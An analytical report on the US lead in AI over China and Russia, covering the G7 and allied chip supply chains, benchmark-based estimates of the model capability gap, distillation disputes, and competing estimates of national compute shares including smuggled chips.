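# The United States' lead in AI and advanced technology: its place in the G7 and its standing against China and Russia

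## What is being compared, and what dominance can mean

The United States has the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models and most of the computing power behind them. China comes second. It is close behind in models and far behind in computing power, but ahead in electricity, refined raw materials and device manufacturing. Russia has no model near the front, although its army uses AI in combat in Ukraine. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, calls the AI world bipolar, with everyone outside the United States and China hoping for an advantage in some part of the technology.

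This position has encouraged a belief in Washington that the United States can "lock in" its advantage and turn it into lasting geopolitical power. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research firm Rhodium Group, describes this belief as hubris. Whether the study is right depends partly on which countries are counted on the American side and partly on what dominance means.

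### The G7 and the allies outside it

The Group of Seven (G7) consists of the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. Their leaders meet once a year. The European Union also takes part, represented by the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission, but it never holds the G7 presidency, which rotates among the seven countries (France in 2026, the United States in 2027). Six of the governments first met at Rambouillet in 1975, after the oil shock, and Canada joined a year later. Russia belonged from 1998 until 2014, when the other members excluded it for annexing Crimea.

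The G7 has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members", according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026). It has no treaty either, and The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and the G7 (Group of Seven)* notes that its summit communiqués are not binding. The 2025 and 2026 summits produced no joint communiqué, only separate statements on particular subjects. The members remain rich. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?* puts their combined output in 2025 at about $55 trillion, some 45% of the world economy. Their share was about 70% in the mid-1970s.

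AI has been on the G7's agenda since at least 2023, when the group began work on a common framework for governing it. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for AI at Évian in June 2026, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. But any total for the G7's strength in AI combines what seven governments and their companies hold separately, and nobody can direct all of it.

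The G7 is also the wrong group for comparing strength in chips. Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, South Korea makes most of the specialised memory used alongside them, and the Netherlands has the only company that sells the most advanced machines for printing circuits. None of the three is a member, though South Korea attended the 2026 summit as a guest and the Netherlands has a voice through the EU. Yet *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts all three, with Germany and Japan, among the countries that control chokepoints in the AI supply chain, meaning steps that so few firms or countries control that they can deny them to others.

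Goujon and colleagues therefore use a wider grouping, the G7+, which consists of the G7, all EU states, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. They convert market shares into scores from 0 to 4. For semiconductors, the United States scores 0.7, China 0.6 and the rest of the G7+ 2.5. The score averages equipment, materials and fabrication, so it leaves out chip design, where American firms are strongest. In the physical production of chips, however, the United States without its partners is about level with China.

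American governments have been assembling these partners for years. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists a chip alliance, mining agreements, industrial pacts with Taiwan and South Korea, and Dutch and Japanese alignment with American export controls (legal rules that ban sending certain goods, software or services abroad, or require a license to do so). Pax Silica is also the name of the US-led grouping for securing AI supply chains. As of April 2026, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, the grouping's signatories included South Korea and the Netherlands but only three G7 members: the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Taiwan supported the declaration but is not listed as a signatory.

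### From chip to model

A frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, depends on a long physical supply chain that starts with chip design. Engineers at a firm such as Nvidia design a processor that performs huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, then send the design to another company's factory. American companies lead in chip design. Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and Huawei of China supplies a small but growing share.

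Chip manufacture combines logic and memory. A factory called a foundry prints the logic circuits, which do the calculating, onto silicon wafers. Printing the finest patterns at scale requires EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells the machines. Each costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build, according to the think tank MacroPolo. Meanwhile, memory makers stack their own chips into high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it working. In the last main step, advanced packaging, the manufacturer mounts logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The research group Epoch AI estimates that logic fabrication takes place about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging about 8 weeks before.

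A shortage of any one component holds up the whole chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows that packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory replaced it during 2025. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC does about 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, hold roughly 85% of the market for high-bandwidth memory, and Micron of the United States has the rest. By the end of 2025, memory accounted for about two-thirds of what the four leading American chip designers spent on components, so most of their component spending probably went to South Korea and Taiwan.

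The finished chips go into data centres, where cables join thousands of them to work on one task. Most belong to hyperscalers, the largest data centre operators, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The United States is the strongest country at this step. It hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, though the number of buildings is a poor measure of how much computing goes on inside them.

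Data centres need a lot of electricity. The world's AI data centres had a capacity of 29.6 gigawatts in 2025, which Stanford HAI compares to the peak demand of New York state. China has the advantage in electricity supply, and Goujon and colleagues expect it to have more electricity available for AI by 2030 than the whole G7+.

A developer with chips and power can train a model, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers run the model on text, code and images, compare its predictions with the right answers, and adjust the parameters to make the next predictions slightly better. Further rounds train it to follow instructions and work through problems. Failed experiments also use compute, so a developer needs far more than the final run consumes. American companies are strongest in the most capable models, while Chinese companies are strongest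 in cheap open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify them.

Inference means running a trained model to answer users or do work. Its cost rises with use, and a country short of chips may have an excellent model but be unable to offer it to many people. American firms can serve the most users from their data centres, while Chinese open-weight models let customers do some of the computing on their own machines.

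Private companies own most of this chain. Segal compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of American private investment in AI in 2024. American strength in AI is largely the strength of a few firms that Washington has legal power over but does not run.

### Four meanings of dominance

The simplest meaning of dominance is a lead in time, measured by how many months the follower takes to reach what the leader already has. Goujon and colleagues put the gap between the best American and Chinese models since 2023 at three to fourteen months, depending on the date. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, traces the dispute over how much such a lead matters to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude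 models, and others who want strict controls argue that a fairly small head start could become decisive once models do most of that work. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, regards recursive self-improvement as one more step in ordinary development. If he is right, a lead of a few months is a commercial advantage that the leader has to win again with every release.

A country's share is the fraction of a world total that it owns, hosts, uses or produces, and it matters which of these is measured. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch also estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The first figure measures location and the second ownership, so a Google data centre in Finland counts only towards the second.

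People easily mistake a country's share of use for a technical lead. In the index by Goujon and colleagues, China scores 2.7 for AI models and the United States 2.5, although they report that every model that has advanced the frontier since 2023 was American. China can score higher because the scores include adoption as well as performance, and cheap models that anyone may download spread widely.

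The third sense is the power to deny something to others, which rests on chokepoints. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, adds to the usual definition of a chokepoint the condition that the buyer can neither do without the input nor replace it. The market for such an input can be tiny. Germanium, a by-product of zinc, goes into the core of the fibre-optic cable that AI data centres use in great quantity. The world produces very little of it, and about 79% of that comes from China. American power to deny depends partly on other countries, whose factories make much of what China lacks. The MIT Center for International Studies makes this point about the chip controls, which rely on suppliers in Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

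Most people who speak of dominance probably mean the fourth sense, the power to make another government do what it otherwise would not have done. The United States sometimes has this power. Huawei tried to sell small numbers of AI chips in the Gulf and South-East Asia, but according to Goujon and colleagues, the efforts fizzled out under the threat of an American reaction. But when President Trump asked the G7 to take Russia back in 2018 and 2019, the other leaders refused. Cutting off access to a technology can also push other countries away. After an American order cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that countries needed to "build out and diversify", as ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) reported.

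A country can have far more compute than its rival and still be only months ahead, as an invented example shows. Suppose the world has 1,000 units of compute. Country A has 700, country B has 150, country C has only 5, and the rest of the world has 145. In January, A finishes a new model using 200 units. B's researchers study what A has published, find some methods that need less compute, and train their own model on the answers of A's model, a practice called distillation. In May they match A's model using 60 units. A has 70% of the world's compute and B has 15%, but A's lead is only four months. The extra compute still lets A serve many more users and run more experiments.

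Country C has half a percent of the compute and could not train such a model at all. But it has a formidable power to deny others advanced chips, because it has the only factory that makes a lens needed in every machine that prints them. Suppose A and B keep six months of spare lenses and would take five years to make their own. If C stopped deliveries, neither would get new advanced chips for four and a half years.

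But if A buys most of C's lenses and also guarantees C's defence, C will find it hard to refuse when A asks it to stop selling to B. A can then deny B the lenses, but this power depends on a factory A does not own and on C continuing to agree.

### Main events since 2022

- October 2022: The United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them.
- 2023: China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, an early response to the chip controls.
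- December 2024: Washington extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that month.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model. It briefly matched the top American model in February, according to Stanford's AI Index, in a summary reposted by CFA UK.
- May 2025: The Trump administration withdrew a Biden-era rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips and tightened other chip controls.
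- July 2025: Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete packages of American AI technology.
- October 2025: China announced that magnets made anywhere with as little as 0.1% of certain Chinese rare earths would need its licence.
- November 2025: China put that rule off for a year under a trade truce with the United States.
- January 2026: The United States and its partners formalised the Pax Silica declaration.
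- June 2026: Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all customers to comply with the American order, days before the G7 met at Évian.
- 19 November 2026: A new American rule took effect. It requires licences for chips in data centres that rent significant compute to Chinese-headquartered companies, and for many chip exports to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, as set out in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
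- 23 November 2026: The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, with six other South-East Asian entities.
- 29 November 2026: The White House adviser Kevin Hassett said controls would tighten further if Washington confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, as reported by Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

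## How far American models are ahead of Chinese ones

The best American models outperform the best Chinese ones on almost every broad test, but the size of the lead varies by test. In 2026, evaluators and analysts estimated the lead at six weeks to eight months, and two of their estimates for the same Chinese model differed by a factor of three.

Estimates of the American lead differ partly because they measure different things. Some count the months between an American model first reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. Others compare scores on a public leaderboard. A few compare how well the models do real work, such as repairing a program.

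Counting months this way looks backward, to when the leader reached the follower's current level. A lead is the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's current level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), calculates both figures for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. American models had reached K3's level four to five months earlier. But at their previous pace, Chinese models would need until March 2027 to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, giving a lead of about 11 months. The forward figure is larger whenever the leader is improving faster than the follower, but it is a forecast, so nearly everyone publishes the backward one.

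### Months behind on a combined scale

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into one scale using item response theory, a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. In a school, this lets an examiner compare a student who sat the hard paper with one who sat the easy paper, as long as enough other students sat both.

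Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on its Capabilities Index, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The index's scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

The individual lags are less certain than the average suggests. DeepSeek's V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached that score eight months earlier, on 31 March. But Epoch's uncertainty range for V3.2 is 141.0 to 147.2, which includes the scores of OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and o3, from April 2025. The true lag could therefore be little more than seven months or more than eleven.

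The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a Chinese model seven points behind is about half a year behind.

This conversion from points to months depends on the pace of progress, which has increased. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. At 20 points a year, the same seven-point gap equals only about four months. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of eight points but only four months. As progress speeds up, a follower can therefore fall further behind in ability while its lag in months stays the same.

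In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was roughly level with GPT-5 and about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The table compares DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in CAISI's results.

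| Benchmark | Type of task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 90% | 6 |
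| FrontierScience | Expert scientific reasoning | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 |

The two models are within seven points of each other on six of the nine benchmarks and more than 30 points apart on the other three.

CAISI also gives each model an overall score, on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task (odds of 1 to 1), a model 200 points stronger has a 75% chance (3 to 1), and one 400 points stronger has a 90% chance (9 to 1). GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a gap of 460 points.

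The same difference in ability produces a smaller gap in scores on easy tests. By the same arithmetic, if the weaker model already solves 90% of the tasks, a model 400 points stronger solves about 99%. The gap is nine percentage points, compared with 40 on the harder task. Most of the mathematics and science tests in the table are easy in this sense.

### Votes and real work

Stanford's 2026 AI Index reported the smallest well-known figure for the gap. In March 2026, the best American model was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on a leaderboard where users see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one.

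The percentage means very little because such leaderboards use Elo ratings, as chess does, in which only the difference between two ratings matters and the zero point is arbitrary. If the leader has 1,500 points, 2.7% is about 40 points, and a player 40 points ahead should win about 56% of games. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every predicted win rate unchanged but reduce the lead to 1.6%. The figure does show that users, asking their ordinary questions, only slightly preferred the American model.

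Users sometimes prefer a Chinese model to its American rivals. In July 2026 Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top a leaderboard where users vote on the visible parts of websites, with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Anthropic's Fable 5, The Decoder reported. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-grade mathematics problems, Kimi K3 solved about 39%, while some American models came close to 90%. Most voters can judge whether a web page looks good, but few could check answers to such problems, and fewer still would think to ask for them.

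Tests of real work also give mixed results. GDPval-AA uses Elo ratings to rank models on tasks from actual jobs. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 1,846 there in October 2026, just behind the 1,866 of Anthropic's Opus 5.5, according to 凤凰网's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific research tasks done on a computer, K3.1 Pro solved 34% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026).

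### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from who picks the tests. When Moonshot announced K3, it published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. By scaling01's count, 24 of the 35 test vision or agentic tasks, and none test hacking, biology or chemistry. Even among the benchmarks Moonshot chose, K3 lost to Fable 5 on 23.

The measured gap also depends on whether developers have seen the questions. Once a test is public, its questions can end up in training data, or a developer can practise on very similar ones. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks, so that 60% of it came from tests with private questions or withheld answers. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one, K3.1 Pro, grew from three points to 12, although the models had not changed.

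The nine extra points can't all be put down to practice on public questions, because the company changed the subjects tested as well as how much of the index is secret. K3.1 Pro did worst on the new science test and on a revised set of very hard academic questions, but it came first of all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test in both versions of the index. The old index may therefore have overstated Chinese models' abilities partly because it contained less of what they are bad at.

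The choice of index can change the estimated lag severalfold, even for the same model in the same week. In July, scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months behind on Epoch's, based on a preliminary score. He prefers Epoch's index because its designers estimate the difficulty of each test from the results, while Artificial Analysis sets the weights by hand and gives more than half to programming and agent tasks. He regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness. That seems fair, and since the two indexes would then measure different things, both lags could be right.

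None of these methods can include models that outsiders have not tested. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, fifteen weeks before the public got Fable 5, which is about as strong, on 9 June. A lag based on public release dates misses that time and so understates the American lead. Chinese developers also use their models internally before release, which offsets some of the error. Outsiders don't know for how long, so only the companies could work out how much larger the lead is.

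### The case against CAISI's eight months

CAISI is not a neutral party. NIST calls it a key part of its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", and President Trump's AI Action Plan instructs it to evaluate Chinese models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI likely has a political agenda, and objects that its chart shows a widening gap while the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady one.

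CAISI's estimate of the lag is also open to doubt on technical grounds. CAISI gives its five fields equal weight, but hacking and abstract puzzles each have only one of the nine benchmarks in the table, so those two tests count for 40% of the total. PortBench adds another 10%. Half of the weight therefore falls on the three tests where DeepSeek did worst, while the three mathematics tests share 20%. CAISI built PortBench itself and has not published it, so DeepSeek cannot check the result. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. The lag is also hard for outsiders to reproduce because it comes from a chart that uses 16 benchmarks, not just the nine in the table.

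In CAISI's defence, it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own GPQA-Diamond score to rule out a faulty installation. It also included tests that favour the trailing model, such as GPQA-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped from its index in September 2026 because models had saturated it. Including that test in April would have made the gap look smaller, if anything.

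The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reached a similar result for hacking. On 70 tests of narrow skills, it placed DeepSeek V4 Pro between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 (November 2025), according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). CAISI had also matched the model with GPT-5. But UK AISI put the overall lag of the leading open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that China was falling further behind in the first half of 2026.

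UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. The testers also asked the models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so about 20 times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison reflects what those models can do, but the public versions would refuse much of this work.

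So eight months is a defensible estimate of the gap for one model in April 2026, on tests weighted towards the areas where Chinese models perform worst. Epoch, which has no such mandate, found an average gap of seven months, which suggests that CAISI's politics did not distort the result much. The claim that the gap was widening had weaker support at the time.

### Where the newest models stand

The gap has widened since then. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored a record 174 points on Epoch's index. Epoch reported on 17 November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Even two American models that tie on the index can differ in usefulness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch's staff graded six recent models on tasks from their own work, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 percentage points below Fable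 5.2.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot, is the strongest Chinese open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares it with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on the Progress Index, Artificial Analysis's second scale, which is for comparing models over long periods. K3.1 Pro scores 337 and Fable 5.2 scores 368. An earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, had reached K3.1 Pro's level at the start of September, 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because a lag keeps growing until the follower releases a better model. Counting to 23 October, when Moonshot opened the model to paying users, gives 52 days. The lag can therefore be correctly reported as anything from about seven weeks to three months, depending on the date used.

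China does worse on the Intelligence Index. On 8 December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places, according to 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Fable 5.2. The gap had been 12 points in late October, on the same version of the index. Artificial Analysis had replaced much of the index since January, so the four-point gap that the article cites for that month is not a reliable comparison.

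Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is harder to place. According to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), Alibaba announced in mid-November that the model had scored near the top of coding benchmarks, ahead of both Fable 5.1 and K3.1 Pro. Three weeks later, MiniMax-M4 was the leading Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's broader Intelligence Index, so Qwen4-Max had either scored lower or not been ranked. Alibaba has not released the weights, which limits what outsiders can check. DeepSeek's experience with CAISI is a reason to wait for independent tests.

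Chinese developers have also lost some of their price advantage. In April, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the nearest comparable American model on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared costs. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Intelligence Index and cost $1.01 per task, while GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 42 and cost $5.08.

The best Chinese models are probably two or three months behind American ones in everyday programming and office work, and probably six months or more behind in advanced mathematics, scientific research and hacking. Those last three are the fields where a government would most want to be ahead.

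### Distillation and the dispute over it

China has stayed this close despite a shortage of advanced chips, and American officials attribute much of this to distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. A company using distillation writes many prompts, such as programming problems, and sends them to the stronger model through ordinary accounts. It keeps the answers that pass a check, such as whether code runs, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It can also ask the stronger model to grade its own model's attempts, and train on the grades. Either way, the company avoids much of the expensive trial and error through which the stronger model's developer learned what a good answer looks like.

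Distillation only works on models that the follower can use, so the follower has to wait for each release. It also learns little about tasks that the model refuses. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor results in hacking. That would make sense if American safeguards block most of the answers that a copier would need, but the results could also be poor because K3's developers trained it less on hacking.

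On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). Anthropic had already traced several such campaigns to Chinese developers. Distillation is common in the industry and not in itself illegal, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

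Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Moonshot instead attributes K3's progress to its own inventions in model design, such as a new way for the model to weigh the different parts of a long text. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, adds that K3.1 Pro improved on K3 after American companies had strengthened their defences against copying, which would be hard to explain if Chinese models owed everything to distillation.

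Neither reply settles much. A new design changes how a model processes its training data, but that data can still come from any source, including a rival's model. Moonshot's product site, Kimi, describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more computing spent on the later stages of training, so it inherited whatever K3 had learned before the defences were in place. Still, the extra training produced real gains, and 佘 is right that distillation cannot be the whole explanation.

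It is unclear how much distillation has contributed to the narrowing gap. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 finds that Chinese models began to improve faster than American ones between August and October 2025, which might mark the start of large-scale distillation, though he considers this evidence weak. Repeating a result is usually easier than reaching it first, and developers can train specifically for the tests in a popular index.

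American defences against copying should by now provide a better test of how much it helped Chinese models. If copying was the main reason they stayed close, they should fall behind as it becomes harder. The gap on the Intelligence Index grew by half between late October and early December. But Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in those six weeks, and their Chinese rivals were still short of chips, so the gap might have grown just as much without any new defences.

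## How much computing power each country has

Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, but estimates of how short differ widely. Depending on the source, China has from 5% to 39% of the world's AI compute, and the United States has from 31% to 75%. Much of the disagreement comes from sources counting different things.

A country's compute can mean the chips its firms own, the chips on its soil, the chips its firms use (including those they rent abroad) or the chips it makes. If a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre from Oracle, an American company, the chips are American by ownership, Malaysian by location and Chinese by use. They are Taiwanese by manufacture, or American if the designer counts as the maker. China makes relatively few AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

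Most estimates measure computing power in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in this unit is its top speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a fast but imprecise kind of calculation, divided by the top speed of the Nvidia H100, a leading chip from 2022, at the same arithmetic. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, according to figures in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. By the same figures, the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls on China, counts as 0.15.

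### Why the estimates conflict

| Method | What it counts | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs records | Compute that ended up in each country | Since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Sales and company data | Compute that firms own | End of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% |
| List of large clusters | Known AI supercomputers | Up to 2025 | About 75% | Incomplete |
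| Chinese white paper | "Intelligent computing capacity" | 2025 or earlier | 31% | 39% |

The first three estimates come from Epoch AI. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so Epoch's customs-based count uses trade records to trace where they go next, and adds the chips that China makes for itself. The American share is still rising. It reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the compute, because many of its chips are weaker models. The average AI chip in China has about half the rated speed of the average chip elsewhere.

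Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates ownership by first estimating what each chip designer has sold, then dividing the chips among buyers using company disclosures, capital spending and analysts' estimates. The share owned by the five American companies, all hyperscalers, had risen from 63% in early 2024. Google was the largest owner, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly in chips it designed itself. All Chinese companies together owned less computing power than any one of the five.

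Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were about a quarter of the world total, so the total was about 20 million, and China's 5% was about 1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone had more than China, with about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly all of it in other companies' data centres.

The 20 million is a count of chips sold, and installing them takes time. Epoch estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. The delay lowers every country's usable total, but it changes their shares only if some countries install chips faster than others.

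The 5% figure understates the total compute in China. When Epoch published it in early April 2026, it left out smuggled chips. It also covers only chips designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei. ChinaTalk lists nine smaller Chinese chipmakers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, whose sales total about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Including them would add another 1% of the world total.

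By contrast, Epoch's older data on clusters probably overstate the American share, because researchers can list only the supercomputers they know about and Chinese owners disclose little. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used the data up to July 2025, treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound because those figures covered only verified systems.

The Chinese figure of 39% comes from a white paper by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. *MODELING AI-DRIVEN PRODUCTION AND COMPETITIVENESS* (Qian and Liu, 2025) cites it as evidence that China already has notable advantages in the total volume of AI computing. But 39% of the world total at the end of 2025 would have been nearly 8 million H100-equivalents, and China's own official figure is far smaller. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a Chinese government speech that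 put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). That equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 8% of the world total, if the speech counted 16-bit calculations, and about 0.8 million, or 4%, if it counted 8-bit ones.

CAICT's 39% is therefore not a usable estimate of China's current share of the world's AI compute. It must describe something else, or a much earlier time. "Intelligent computing" may well include older and weaker machines that Epoch doesn't count. The white paper also came out before most of today's chips existed, because the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025 alone.

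Even good estimates go out of date quickly. The amount of compute sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments of Google's TPU chips alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents, about twice the ownership count's total for all Chinese companies nine months earlier.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nvidia originally sold these chips to buyers elsewhere, so the world total of 20 million already includes them. Adding them to the 1 million from the ownership count gives China about 6% of the world's compute at the low estimate, 8% at the median and 13% at the high estimate, where smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute.

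Epoch used evidence from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it collected the cases in American indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that was sending them on to China. The other involves Megaspeed, which the US government has since blacklisted. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

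Epoch then guessed that the known cases made up between 10% and 80% of all smuggling, with a median of 25%. The total would be about 350,000 H100-equivalents if the share were 80%, and 2.8 million if it were 10%. Epoch also allowed for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, and arrived at a median estimate of 530,000.

To estimate sales within China, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers journalists had found by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Dealers are fairly easy to find because selling these chips is legal there. This gave a median estimate of 700,000. Combining this with the other estimate produced the final figure of 660,000.

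The low estimate is much better supported than the others because nearly all of it comes from specific allegations. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these, but Epoch is almost certain the true total is above 300,000.

Other researchers have reached similar totals, though partly by the same method. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk used that figure to estimate a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch modelled its count of dealers on the CNAS work. An error in the CNAS assumptions could affect all three estimates.

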